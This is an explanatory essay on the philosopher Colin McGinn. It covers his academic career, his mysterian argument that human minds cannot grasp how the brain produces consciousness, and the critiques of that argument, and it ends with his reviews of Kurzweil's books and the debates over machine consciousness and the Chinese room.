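# Colin McGinn: his career in the philosophy of mind and his writing on AI and Ray Kurzweil

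## Who is Colin McGinn, and how did his career run?

Colin McGinn (born 10 March 1950) is a British philosopher who has worked mostly on the mind. He is best known for claiming that consciousness has a natural explanation in the workings of the brain, but that human beings will never be able to grasp it. He set out this view, which philosophers call mysterianism, in a 1989 article, "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" The philosopher Mark Rowlands holds the article largely responsible for reviving debate about the nature of experience, according to *Colin McGinn*, a profile on the website of Closer To Truth, an American television series about science and philosophy.

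He also figures in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), partly because he reviewed books by Ray Kurzweil in 1999 and 2013 and rejected the account of mind in both. Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who predicts that machines will match and then surpass human minds. Anyone who forecasts a conscious computer relies, openly or not, on some idea of what makes a brain conscious, and McGinn holds that nobody has one that works.

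### The terms of the problem

Consciousness here means having experience, such as feeling pain or seeing red. There is something it is like to be in such a state. Intelligence seems separate from consciousness, or at least separable from it. A smoke alarm responds to smoke and a pocket calculator does sums correctly, but hardly anyone thinks that either feels anything.

The mind-body problem is the question of how a physical brain gives rise to conscious experience. Brains consist largely of cells that pass signals along fibres called axons and dendrites. Anatomists can describe these fibres in great detail, but nothing in their descriptions explains why the signalling should come with an experience of red. In *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026, Robert Lawrence Kuhn quotes him on this mismatch: "Nor is there anything reddish about axons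 and dendrites."

Materialism is the view that the mind is entirely physical, so that a pain is just something going on in the brain and a complete account of the neurons would leave nothing out. Dualism is the view that the mind is something other than matter. Both views have well-known problems. The materialist has to make it believable that a throbbing toothache is only cells firing, while the dualist has to explain how a non-physical mind could move a physical arm, or why a blow to the head should affect the mind. As Kuhn reports him, McGinn thinks that anyone who looks steadily at the neurons must declare them irrelevant (dualism), claim that they are all there is (materialism) or look for a middle way. Anthony Campbell, reviewing *The Mysterious Flame*, McGinn's popular book on consciousness, says that McGinn finds materialism plainly false. McGinn is not a dualist either, because he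 thinks consciousness has a natural explanation.

Strong AI is the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind. The American philosopher John Searle coined the term to attack the claim. If strong AI is true, silicon would do as well as nerve cells, provided it ran the same program. A materialist can reject strong AI by holding that the biology of the brain does something no program could do on its own, though people sometimes treat the thesis as a consequence of materialism. Strong AI is also a much stronger claim than that computers can be useful or clever, since a machine might beat every human at chess and it could still be an open question whether it had a mind.

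### Manchester and Oxford

McGinn studied psychology before philosophy. He failed the 11-plus, the exam that then decided which English children went to academic grammar schools, and got into a grammar school in Blackpool only later, through the exams he took at about sixteen. In 1968 he began studying psychology at the University of Manchester, where he earned a first-class BA in 1971 and an MA in 1972, both in psychology. "I first mastered psychology (two degrees, first class)", he wrote on his blog in September 2026, correcting an essay that had presented him as a man of one discipline.

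Jesus College, Oxford, admitted McGinn in 1972 to study for a Bachelor of Letters (BLitt), a postgraduate research degree. His adviser, Michael Ayers, recommended that he switch to the Bachelor of Philosophy (BPhil), and he did. The BPhil was a postgraduate degree with examinations as well as a thesis, and was Oxford's usual route into teaching philosophy.

In 1973, still new to philosophy, McGinn sat for the John Locke Prize, a voluntary two-day examination for Oxford's philosophy postgraduates, thinking it would be good practice. In *Old Scores*, a 1990 review for the London Review of Books, he recalled nearly giving up and coming away convinced that he had a long way to go. A. J. Ayer, an examiner for the prize and one of the most famous British philosophers of the period, then told him that nobody could read his handwriting. McGinn would have to dictate his answers to a typist in front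 of an invigilator, and pay them both. Ayer told him that he was "worth it", and McGinn won the prize.

He received the BPhil in 1974. His thesis, which he wrote under Ayers and P. F. Strawson, was on the semantics of Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who explained a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it would be true. Most of the articles McGinn published in the 1970s are about logic, meaning and metaphysics, and the mind became his main subject afterwards.

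### Four universities

McGinn became a lecturer at University College London in 1974. He stayed for eleven years, the last as a reader, a British rank just below professor. In 1985 he succeeded Gareth Evans as Wilde Reader in Mental Philosophy at Oxford, and in 1990 he moved to the United States to become a full professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey. One of his colleagues there was Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the idea that thinking is a form of computation. His last post was at the University of Miami, which he joined in 2006 as Professor of Philosophy and Cooper Fellow. He also held visiting posts in Los Angeles, Bielefeld, Helsinki, Princeton and elsewhere.

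Secondary sources disagree about some of these dates. Encyclopedia.com's entry, *McGinn, Colin 1950–*, has him at Rutgers from 1988. His curriculum vitae gives 1990, which is the better date because it also fits the five years that Closer To Truth gives for his Oxford post.

### The books on mind

McGinn published *The Character of Mind*, an opinionated introduction to the philosophy of mind, in 1982, while he was at University College London. It covers the mind-body problem, action, the self, and the relation between thought and language. McGinn (1982) said he wanted to give the reader "something definite and stimulating to think about" rather than a cautious survey. The book already contains the difficulty that later made his name, as a puzzle about how to combine the view of the mind we get from introspection with the view we get from observing other people. For the second edition, in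 the 1990s, he added chapters on consciousness, mental content and cognitive science.

*Mental Content* (1989) concerns what makes a thought about one thing and not another. Much of the book discusses externalism, the view that this depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. Two people might have matching brains but live in places where the liquid they both call "water" is chemically different. An externalist would say that their thoughts about it differ too. Reviewers were divided over the book. Among those quoted in *McGinn, Colin 1950–*, K. Quillen found it original and provocative, while Richard Schlagel objected that externalism does not explain how the world people perceive relates to the microscopic world that science describes.

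*The Problem of Consciousness* (1991), a collection of papers, presented McGinn's mysterian position in book form. Its subtitle is *Essays toward a Resolution*. McGinn hopes to resolve the philosophical worry that consciousness must be either a miracle or an illusion, though he thinks nobody can find the scientific explanation. Fodor reviewed the collection in the London Review of Books under the headline "Too hard for our kind of mind?" and recommended it to anyone wondering what had become of the mind-body problem.

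*Problems in Philosophy* (1993) extends the diagnosis to other questions on which philosophers have made little progress, such as free will and the nature of the self. It suggests that these too may remain unanswered because human minds are not equipped to answer them. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen called the book fascinating and described it as offering "an empirical theory to explain the futility of philosophy", though he noted that the phrase was not McGinn's.

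*The Mysterious Flame* (1999) presents the position to general readers, with many references to *Star Trek*. The philosopher Galen Strawson said the book "seems in places designed to annoy professional philosophers", but he noted that McGinn had not written it for them and praised its looseness and dash as excellent for teaching.

McGinn (2004), in *Consciousness and Its Objects*, collects ten connected papers, four of them new, defending the view that consciousness is "both ontologically unproblematic and epistemologically impenetrable". That is, there is nothing strange about consciousness as a part of nature, but people cannot fully understand it. McGinn also asks how anyone knows that there is a mind-body problem, and what the answer means for attempts to solve it. Daniel Stoljar (2005), reviewing the book, notes that McGinn regards it as a sequel to his 1991 collection.

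### Memoir, novels and other subjects

McGinn's 2002 memoir, *The Making of a Philosopher*, covers his life from his teenage years in Blackpool through Manchester and Oxford to Rutgers, and explains a fair amount of philosophy.

Fewer than half of McGinn's two dozen or so books are about the mind. *The Subjective View* (1983) deals with colours and similar qualities, and with words such as "I" and "here" whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. In *Wittgenstein on Meaning* (1984) he argued against Saul Kripke's influential reading of Wittgenstein, on which there is no fact about what rule a speaker is following. His later books cover ethics, logic, Shakespeare, film, sport and disgust, and he has written two novels, *The Space Trap* (1992) and *Bad Patches* (2012). He has also argued for animal rights since the 1980s. In a review of Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which Closer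 To Truth quotes, he called the human treatment of animals "deeply and systematically immoral" and vegetarianism only a minimal response to it.

He did much of this for newspapers and magazines, especially the *London Review of Books* and *The New York Review of Books*. He became a regular reviewer of books about the mind, which is how he came to review Kurzweil's.

### Leaving Miami, and after

McGinn was a prominent hire for the University of Miami. Seth Zweifler (2013), in *Prominent Philosopher to Leave U. of Miami in Wake of Misconduct Allegations*, reports that the philosophy department ranked 44th in the main American ranking in 2004, before McGinn arrived, and 31st in 2011. The ranking's editor, Brian Leiter, said it would not surprise him if the department fell out of the top 40 once McGinn left.

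In autumn 2012 a graduate student who had been McGinn's research assistant complained to the university of sexual harassment, alleging that he had sent her sexually explicit e-mails and text messages. McGinn denied behaving improperly. Midway through that academic year he signed an agreement to resign, effective at the end of December 2013. The student sued the university, McGinn and another professor in October 2015. Daily Nous' *U. Miami Settles Lawsuit With Grad Student* (2016) reported a settlement a year later, which bars the parties from discussing it.

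McGinn has written that his resignation was not an admission of guilt and that he fully expected to move to another university. He has not held a regular post since resigning. In August 2014, East Carolina University administrators refused to approve him for a one-year endowed professorship after the philosophy department had chosen him, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *East Carolina U. Blocks Hiring of Philosophy Professor Accused of Sexual Harassment*.

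He kept publishing, and MIT Press brought out three of his books in 2015: *Prehension*, on the hand's role in human evolution; *Inborn Knowledge*, on innate ideas; and *Philosophy of Language*, a guide to the subject's classic papers. A fourth, *Philosophical Provocations* (McGinn, 2017), contains 55 short essays on subjects from consciousness to altruism and the relation between God and the Devil, with almost none of the usual scholarly apparatus. In a review, Simon Blackburn (2018) called it bold and "beautifully clear".

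Most of his recent philosophy, though, has gone straight onto his blog. In *Benefits of Cancellation*, McGinn describes the blog as one result of no longer being a full-time professor. This is roughly right, since the archive goes back to August 2007 but the entries are patchy until the summer of 2013 and almost monthly after that. By late September 2026 the index ran to 205 pages at ten posts a page, or about two thousand posts. They include philosophical essays, short stories, notes on drumming and, lately, some pieces on AI.

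He also uses the blog to assess his own standing, and his assessments vary. In *Mysterian News*, McGinn (2026) claims that his 1989 article reshaped intellectual culture and predicts that mysterianism will become the orthodox view within twenty to fifty years. Rowlands's assessment partly supports the first claim, at least within philosophy, but the prediction is McGinn's alone. He was gloomier a few months later in *Politics and Mystery*, where he observed that universities reward people for knowing things and that a philosopher who announces that a problem is beyond everyone has little to offer a university. He wrote that he was famous for being a mysterian, "but I don't think it helped my career".

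## What is mysterianism, and does the argument for it work?

Mysterianism is the view that consciousness has a natural explanation that human minds cannot grasp. This combination is unusual because most people who believe there is a natural explanation expect scientists to find it one day, and those who think science will never explain consciousness have often concluded that the mind lies outside nature.

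McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) sorts earlier solutions into two kinds, constructive and supernatural. Constructive solutions use some natural feature of the brain to explain consciousness. Functionalism, for example, identifies a pain by its causal role, such as responding to injury and making people wince. McGinn also counts panpsychism as constructive. It holds that all matter contains specks of something like consciousness, and he calls it "merely extravagant". Supernatural solutions bring in an immaterial soul, as Descartes did, or God, as Leibniz did when he proposed that God had set minds and bodies to run in step without affecting each other. McGinn calls his own approach "naturalistic but not constructive" because he thinks a natural feature of the brain is responsible for consciousness but does not expect anyone ever to identify it.

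### The name

The American philosopher Owen Flanagan, who rejects the view, named its supporters "the new mysterians" in 1991, after the rock group Question Mark and the Mysterians. *The Mysterianism of Owen Flanagan's Normative Mind Science* (Leidenhag, 2018) distinguishes them from Flanagan's old mysterians, who were dualists and thought the mind could not be fully understood because it worked on non-natural principles. The new mysterians are naturalists "with a kinky twist": they think consciousness obeys natural laws but that science will never explain it.

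According to Kuhn, McGinn calls his view "transcendental naturalism" and neither chose nor liked the term "mysterian". McGinn's blog essay *Consciousness Demystified* shows why the word fits him badly. In it, he imagines a society in which everyone believes that consciousness is miraculous in itself. He writes that people there would call him an impostor because he attributes the whole mystery to human limitations, and that he would partly agree with them.

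By May 2026, when a New York Times columnist used the word, McGinn was calling it a "catchy coinage" that had helped the idea spread. He said he had predicted that people would first think him eccentric, then within about five years treat his article's thesis as a mainstream position, though not a widely accepted one, and forget who had started it. His only evidence for this history was the column, so it is best read as his own assessment of his influence.

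### Cognitive closure

McGinn starts from the idea that minds are biological products and, like bodies, have strengths and weaknesses. A mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp something that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as what an electron is. The monkey's inability to conceive of electrons is due to the limits of its mind and does not make electrons unreal or peculiar.

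McGinn also gives an imaginary example of a mind that can see a problem but cannot solve it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that all ideas are copies of what people have sensed or felt. McGinn thinks this is false of people, but he imagines a creature for which it is true. The creature could notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why. But it could never form the idea of a molecule, because it has never perceived one, so it could never find the explanation. McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness.

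McGinn openly acknowledges the thinkers he borrowed from. The linguist Noam Chomsky had already distinguished "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not, and Fodor had argued that human minds have built-in limits. McGinn drew most on Thomas Nagel, the American philosopher who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat and later argued that reality may contain things people can never conceive. McGinn writes that he would not have tried to face the problem down had Nagel "not first faced up to it".

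McGinn is more pessimistic than Nagel. Nagel hoped that someone might devise an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that even a creature without them could understand. McGinn doubts that the idea is coherent. Even if it were, he says, such a description would not explain how the experiences depend on the brain.

### The argument step by step

Laid out as steps, the argument for closure is fairly short:

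1. Some natural property of the brain, which McGinn calls P, explains consciousness.
2. Introspection shows people their experiences, but not what it is about the brain that produces them.
3. Perception shows people the brain, but only its spatial, physical features.
4. Inference from physical data leads only to more physical concepts.
5. People have no other way of reaching P, so they are closed to it.

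"P" is a label for whatever explains how brain states cause conscious states. McGinn thinks nobody who believes in consciousness and does not believe in miracles can deny that P exists, because he finds it implausible that brain states cause conscious states for no reason at all. He compares this to the origin of life. Life came from lifeless matter, so something about the way matter is organised must explain how, even if nobody ever works out what it is.

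The step about introspection is the easiest to accept. Someone with toothache is directly aware of the pain, but they will not discover that it depends on neurons, let alone how, by attending to it more closely. Analysing the concept of pain will not help either, just as reflecting on the word "life" would not show how life began.

McGinn also argues from Nagel's example of bats. A full theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. To understand that theory, a person would have to know what echolocation is like for the bat, which nobody does. This argument rules out at most a general theory, not a theory of human experience alone, so McGinn's case against the narrower theory has to rest on the other steps.

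Neuroscientists study the brain by looking at it, with or without instruments. They can see its shape, colour and texture but not the experience its owner is having, and McGinn thinks P is hidden from them in the same way. The senses present things laid out in space, and he cannot see how any arrangement of parts in space would let us understand why there is an experience there. He invites readers to imagine a visible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. He says liquidity is different because a liquid and its molecules are both things in space, so people can understand how the molecules make up the liquid.

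McGinn admits that scientists also believe in many things that nobody can perceive. But he argues that they form these ideas according to a principle of homogeneity, under which the concepts people introduce to explain physical data are themselves physical. People get the idea of a molecule, for example, by thinking of ordinary objects and imagining much smaller ones. Neuroscientists never need to mention consciousness to explain what they observe in the brain, so McGinn argues that they do not need P, the property that explains consciousness, either. He concludes that they will never have a reason to introduce P, however long they continue.

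McGinn's argument depends on how people form concepts, not on how clever they are. He says that descendants with larger frontal lobes couldn't solve the mind-body problem either if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. He leaves open whether every possible mind would fail. A mind that thought about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers, without relying on the senses, might find the problem easy. In 2026 McGinn said he would not rule out an AI solving it.

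### "No and Yes"

McGinn answers the question in his title with "No and Yes". He thinks people cannot solve the scientific problem of finding P and the theory that describes it. They can solve the philosophical problem, which he takes to be the feeling that consciousness must be a miracle. This feeling drives people either to supernatural views or to denying that consciousness exists. They don't need to do either if consciousness has an ordinary explanation that they cannot grasp. For all anyone can tell, the link between brain and experience is as ordinary as the link between the liver and bile.

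McGinn regards his explanation of why the mystery exists, and how it solves the philosophical problem, as the interesting part of his view. After Kuhn summarized his position, McGinn told him that this explanation was "the bit that everyone ignores".

McGinn at first treated free will differently from consciousness. In 1989 he wrote that the concept of free will contained internal incoherencies, and that it was much more reasonable to deny the existence of free will than that of consciousness. By 1993, in *Problems in Philosophy*, he had extended his claim of cognitive closure to free will.

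### Dennett's review

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed *The Problem of Consciousness*, which reprints the 1989 article, for the Times Literary Supplement. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) grants that some phenomena might forever defy human understanding and that McGinn understands the questions about consciousness quite well. But he finds it "embarrassing" that McGinn declared the problem insoluble without looking properly at the sciences working on it.

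Dennett's main complaint is that McGinn considers only what Dennett calls naked brains, meaning brains without tools. People cannot do much long division in their heads, but they can with pencil and paper, and computers let scientists explore models that nobody could have imagined before. McGinn could answer that computers help people work with the concepts they have, whereas his argument is about which concepts they can form. This is a reasonable answer to the point about long division, but a weaker one to the point about computers, because Dennett thinks new tools also lead to new concepts.

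Dennett also says that the monkey is a poor example because it cannot understand questions about electrons any more than the answers, and so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the questions about consciousness. To make a convincing case, he says, McGinn needs a real creature that definitely understands a question but cannot understand the answer. McGinn's creature with the gas would qualify, but he made it up, so it shows only that such a mind is conceivable.

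The analogy with animals may still provide some support for the argument. Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, distinguishes closure that involves language from closure that does not, and argues that Dennett's objection does not affect the analogy with non-linguistic closure in animals. But the analogy supports only the possibility that people are closed to something, and cannot show that this something is consciousness.

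Another of Dennett's objections starts from McGinn's claim in the book that an explanation of consciousness would need a level of description between experience and the physical hardware. Dennett replies that cognitive scientists already have one, the level of software, and that McGinn has described it very well without noticing. But McGinn does consider computation. In a passage that Fodor quotes from the same book, he says that "it remains a mystery how cerebral computations could give rise to consciousness". A description of a pocket calculator's software explains why it gets its sums right, but doesn't make it any less doubtful that the calculator feels anything. Dennett would need to show that a brain's software is different in this respect, and in the review he only asserts it.

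His complaint about McGinn's method is harder to answer. He counted seven uses of "seem" in two pages of the central argument, each introducing a claim that a cognitive scientist would dispute. Much of McGinn's case does rest on what he and his readers can imagine, and people have often been unable to imagine things that turned out to be true.

Dennett also pointed out that McGinn had exaggerated the abilities of people with blindsight, who can guess some features of objects they have no experience of seeing. They guess only when prompted and detect only crude differences, but McGinn had written as though they behaved much like sighted people. His 1989 argument does not depend on this claim about blindsight.

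### Fodor's review, and what counts as an explanation

Fodor was friendlier in the London Review of Books, agreeing with McGinn that the problem is real and will not vanish once philosophers get their concepts straight. He even thinks it is worse than the problem of life. A theory of life has definite abilities to explain, such as eating, healing and reproducing, but it is not clear that there is anything a creature can do only because it is conscious. Fodor does not take a side on whether the problem is too hard for people. Pessimists can point to a long record of failure, and optimists can point to other problems that looked hopeless until someone had a good idea. He says nobody has had a good idea about consciousness so far.

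Fodor objects to the comfort McGinn offers. He says the only notion of explanation people have is explanation for people, and he asks how having no explanation of consciousness differs from having one that makes sense only to God. He is "not consoled by the news that consciousness looks okay to God", since a miracle would look fine to God too. He thinks a materialism that can never explain consciousness is hardly worth defending.

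McGinn could reply by pointing to his imaginary creature. Molecules would explain the behaviour of gases even if no one could conceive of them, and he calls it "deplorably anthropocentric" to assume that reality must fit what people can think. This shows that an explanation can exist without anyone able to understand it, but not that the explanation of consciousness is a natural one.

In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks why mysterians are entitled to rule out gods and souls if people know as little as mysterians say. Demircioğlu goes further and argues that McGinn's reasons for closure contradict his claim that a natural solution exists, though Işıkgil (2017) replies in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism* that the two are consistent. McGinn defends his view by arguing that the alternative to a natural explanation is a miracle, but this gives little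 reason to change their minds to people who don't already reject miracles.

Stoljar doubts that closure would remove the philosophical puzzle even if McGinn were right about everything else. One standard argument against materialism starts from people's seeming able to conceive of all the physical facts without any experience. Stoljar points out that the argument works just as well for physical facts that nobody knows. He compares appealing to such facts with defending the claim that numbers have colours by saying that there may be numbers nobody has thought of yet. That defence doesn't answer the objection that numbers are not the kind of thing that could be coloured.

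McGinn suggests that P might not be objective in the way familiar physical properties are, which would avoid the objection. But then he must explain what else it could be, and on his own view he cannot. Stoljar agrees that the solution lies somewhere in human ignorance, and says the hard part is turning that idea into a detailed answer.

### The weakest step

Anyone who already thinks the mind is part of nature can accept that P exists, and few people would claim to have found it by introspection. The step about inference has much less support. Leidenhag reports that Flanagan attacked it by pointing out that physicists infer electrons, which nobody can see, from what happens in a cloud chamber, and that he accused McGinn of setting the standard of intelligibility too high. The example does not refute McGinn, because he expects physicists to infer unseen physical things from physical evidence.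 But the homogeneity principle is a generalisation about how people have formed concepts so far, and McGinn gives little reason to think it will always hold.

The principle also applies only to someone who starts from purely physical data, and consciousness researchers do not. They ask people what they are experiencing and compare the answers with their brain activity. They want to explain why particular brain activity goes with a particular experience, so experience is part of their data from the start. McGinn examines introspection and perception separately and finds that neither leads to P, but he does not show that the two could not lead to it together.

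McGinn even concedes, to his opponents' benefit, that people may well be able to see intelligible connections between things they know in different ways. He uses this point to reject the suggestion that the link between mind and brain seems mysterious only because people know their experiences through one faculty and their brains through another. But if he is right, it is unclear why people could not look for a theory by using both faculties together. McGinn would probably reply that neither faculty supplies useful concepts, and that combining the two kinds would not produce the third kind that is needed. That may be true, but it is close to what he set out to prove.

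Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that people may be able to represent an answer even if it never makes intuitive sense to them. Quantum mechanics is a plausible example. Dennett quotes the physicist Richard Feynman as saying that nobody understands it, but physicists can write the theory down and test it. A theory of consciousness might likewise be correct and usable but never satisfying. McGinn, however, says that people would stop being puzzled if God handed them P on a plate. He can't know this, since by his own account nobody can form any idea of what P is like.

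The argument therefore makes closure a serious possibility, and closure may well explain why the problem feels so unlike others in science. But the argument does not show that people will never solve the problem.

### Easy to build and hard to understand

In his recent writing, McGinn has put more weight on an idea from the end of the 1989 article, that consciousness may be quite simple. *Is the Problem of Consciousness Hard?* (2025) separates two kinds of difficulty. Objective difficulty depends on how complex a thing is, and McGinn uses the time it took to evolve as a rough guide. By this measure, baboons are a harder problem than bacteria. Subjective difficulty depends on who is trying to understand the thing.

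McGinn argues that pain and vision appeared early and do not need a brain as complex as a mammal's, so consciousness is "not that hard to construct". Language came late and only one species has it, so objectively it is the harder problem, yet people find it much easier to understand. He compares consciousness to flight, which is simple enough for small insects but was very hard for human beings.

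McGinn must then explain why something so simple is so baffling. In *Problems of Consciousness* (2026), he notes that scientists have found out which organ is responsible for the mind, what it consists of and roughly what consciousness is for, but not how the brain produces it. He calls this failure a "meta-mystery" and blames a quirk of the human mind, though he admits he cannot say exactly what it is. This is a more modest position than in 1989, when he traced the failure to the spatial character of perception and the limits of inference from it.

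The case for simplicity is not very strong, because an early origin does not guarantee a simple mechanism. Bacteria evolved photosynthesis billions of years ago, and its chemistry is extremely intricate. McGinn is also less certain about the dates than his argument requires. In *Consciousness, Language, and Mystery* (2025), he calls consciousness "undoubtedly ancient" but also says that nobody knows when it arose, because it leaves no fossils. And it is hard to see how anyone could judge the complexity of a mechanism that, on his view, people cannot conceive of.

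Still, making a thing doesn't require understanding it. Natural selection, a process that involves no understanding, produced conscious brains. If McGinn is right that consciousness is easy to construct, people might one day produce it too, perhaps in a machine, without knowing how they did it.

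## How did McGinn come to write about AI, and does he think a machine could be conscious?

McGinn was writing about conscious machines before anyone called him a mysterian. In 1984 Searle used the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual radio series, to attack strong AI, and the BBC asked McGinn to join a small panel commenting on them. In *A Story About John Searle*, McGinn mostly recalls the boozy lunch after the recording, which ended with Searle standing on his chair to emphasize his point.

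Three years later McGinn contributed the essay "Could a Machine Be Conscious?" to *Mind Waves*, a collection on the mind and brain. His own list of articles also includes "Apes, Humans, Aliens, Vampires and Robots", a 1994 piece written for a book on the moral rights of great apes. He also regularly reviewed books for the literary press, including *Touching a Nerve*, by the philosopher Patricia Churchland, for The New York Review of Books in 2014.

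### "Hello, HAL"

On 3 January 1999, the New York Times Book Review published "Hello, HAL", McGinn's review of three new books: Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*; *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; and *When Things Start to Think*, by Neil Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kurzweil calculated that computers would overtake the human brain in raw computing power around 2020. McGinn left the technical forecasts largely unchallenged and objected to what the authors said about minds.

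McGinn (1999), in *Hello, HAL*, called Kurzweil's book the best of the three and said it "gives you the most bits for your buck". But according to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, he complained that all the books relied too heavily on the Turing test and assumed that people could build a conscious machine while knowing next to nothing about how brains produce consciousness. He thought this ignorance would remain however powerful computers became. A faster processor runs a program sooner, but people would still not know which program, if any, would produce pain.

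The mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine thinks by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. McGinn dismissed this test, known as the Turing test, as an application of behaviourism, which he said even psychologists had abandoned long ago. Behaviourists about the mind hold that being in pain, for example, is only a matter of behaving in certain ways or being disposed to. The usual objection is that a person can be in pain without showing it, like a stoic with toothache, or behave as if in pain without feeling any, like an actor.

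This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that passing the test is all it takes to have a mind, but it is weaker against someone who treats the test only as evidence. People judge that their friends are conscious partly from how they talk, and doing so doesn't make them behaviourists. But talk is worse evidence in a machine, because engineers can make a machine talk like a person without giving it anything else that people have. Searle, who reviewed Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books, pointed out that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious".

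### The Chinese room

McGinn also endorsed Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room. Four days after the review appeared, Moravec (1999) complained to the newspaper in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* that McGinn had called it a "devastating" argument against machine understanding.

In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. When slips of paper with Chinese questions come in, the person looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers. Readers of Chinese outside think that someone in the room understands them, but the person inside has no idea what the slips mean. A computer running a program also just handles symbols according to rules. Searle argues that if following the program doesn't give the person an understanding of Chinese, running it doesn't give a computer one either. In his view, a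 program has only syntax, or rules for arranging symbols, whereas thoughts also have semantics, which means they are about something.

In his own review, Searle adapted the argument to chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Kurzweil suggested that it had been thinking. Searle imagined a man who does not know chess but wins games by looking up meaningless symbols in a book. The man would not understand chess, and Searle thought that Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, did not either. He accepted all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power for the sake of argument, but said they made no difference to the question of consciousness.

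### Half a million years for one answer

Moravec replied that computer scientists find the Chinese room absurd. He estimated that a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes to produce each second of intelligent conversation. At one step per second without rest, that would be about 1.6 trillion steps.

These numbers somewhat weaken Searle's argument. He relies on readers picturing the room and feeling sure that nothing in it understands Chinese, but nobody can picture half a million years of clerical work, so that feeling is weak evidence. Still, the numbers don't show that the room understands Chinese. Searle claims that following rules is the wrong kind of activity to produce understanding, and 16 trillion steps of it are still rule-following. Moravec could say that quantity matters in brains, since no single neuron understands anything and billions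 of them together do. He would be right, but people know this about brains because they have brains and understand things, and they have no similar reason to believe it about the room.

Moravec's other reply is better. He says that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols across the mountain of paper, and he sees no reason why the person doing the work should share it. Searle usually answers this kind of reply by supposing that the person memorises the rules and does everything in their head, so the understanding can't be in the paper. Here the numbers do favour Moravec, because the person would have to memorise billions of notes, and it is hard to be confident about what would be going on in a head like that.

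Moravec has more difficulty explaining how a pattern can have a meaning. He says that programmers treat the same kind of memory pattern as a number at one time and as text at another, and that in a robot it might be a belief or a goal. But this sounds like meaning that somebody assigns to the pattern. Searle distinguishes features that depend on observers from those that do not, and a toothache belongs to the second group because it hurts whether or not anyone interprets it as hurting.

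In Moravec's line of thought, a mind is whatever someone can find by interpreting a pattern in the right way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam saw that some interpretation should then find a mind in the jostling particles of a rock, and he took this as a reason to reject the whole approach. Moravec accepted the implication in the last chapter of his book, which McGinn found "bizarre and incomprehensible". Defenders of machine minds can avoid attributing minds to rocks by requiring that a system's parts affect one another in the right way, as a computer's parts do and a rock's mostly don't. But then the physical workings matter as well as the interpretation.

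McGinn's enthusiasm for the Chinese room is slightly surprising, since he thinks nobody can know what property, P, makes a brain conscious. If P is unknown, how can he be sure that it isn't a matter of running the right program? He could answer that people can understand programs but cannot understand P. That answer is consistent, but it makes his rejection of strong AI depend on the argument for cognitive closure, which is much more disputed than the Chinese room.

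McGinn's complaint about ignorance requires only that nobody at present knows how brains produce experience, which is hard to deny. It does not depend on his thesis of cognitive closure, that human minds are unable to find out. The complaint would still apply if Moravec were right about the Chinese room, because a machine might understand Chinese, in the sense of using it correctly to think about the world, and still have no conscious experience.

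### Kurzweil's two kinds of consciousness

Kurzweil set out his view most directly in a debate at MIT with the computer scientist David Gelernter. In the transcript, *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), he separates subjective consciousness from apparent consciousness, which means seeming conscious to others. Kurzweil thinks a machine needs apparent consciousness to pass the Turing test, because it would have to master human emotion, including being funny and expressing affection. He had expected since 1999 that a machine would pass in 2029.

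Kurzweil says that subjective consciousness, meaning actually having experiences, is not a scientific concept, because nobody could build a consciousness detector without building in philosophical assumptions. He joked that Searle's detector would check for human neurotransmitters and Dennett's would check whether the thing could reflect on itself. He still thinks people can't ignore the question, because morality and law depend on which beings can suffer. He believes that consciousness emerges from complex systems whatever they are made of, and he admits that this is not a scientific view either.

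McGinn's charge of behaviourism therefore only partly fits Kurzweil, who relies on the Turing test as a measure of human-level intelligence but distinguishes seeming conscious from being conscious. He seems to have been cautious in the 1999 book as well. Searle reports that Kurzweil did not claim to know that machines would be conscious, only that they would say they were and that people would come to believe them.

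The complaint about ignorance fits better. Gelernter argued that he could carry out any program by hand, step by step, and could not imagine a new consciousness appearing as he did so. Kurzweil answered that Gelernter was thinking of the simple software of the time, and that consciousness would emerge from the complexity of a system with 100 trillion connections working at once, like a brain. But saying that consciousness would emerge does not explain why it would, and McGinn says that explanation is missing. Searle had also argued that running many processes in parallel adds nothing in principle, because an ordinary symbol-manipulating computer can carry out any computation that a network can.

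### Could there be one, could we build one, could we tell?

People who argue about conscious machines often confuse three claims: that a machine could be conscious, that people could knowingly build one, and that they could tell when they had.

McGinn's view allows that a machine could be conscious. P is a natural property, so an artificial object that had it would be conscious too. His recent remark, reported by Kuhn, that consciousness is not hard to construct "from an engineering point of view" suggests he doesn't think only evolution could produce it. But his view doesn't imply that computers could be conscious. P might require living cells, and by his own account people cannot find out whether it does. Searle likewise has no objection in principle to conscious hardware with a different chemistry from neurons, provided it duplicates whatever in the brain causes consciousness.

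McGinn does not accept that people could knowingly build a conscious machine, at least if that means designing one from a theory of how consciousness works. In the 1999 review, his reason was that no one had such a theory at the time, but his thesis of cognitive closure implies that humans never will.

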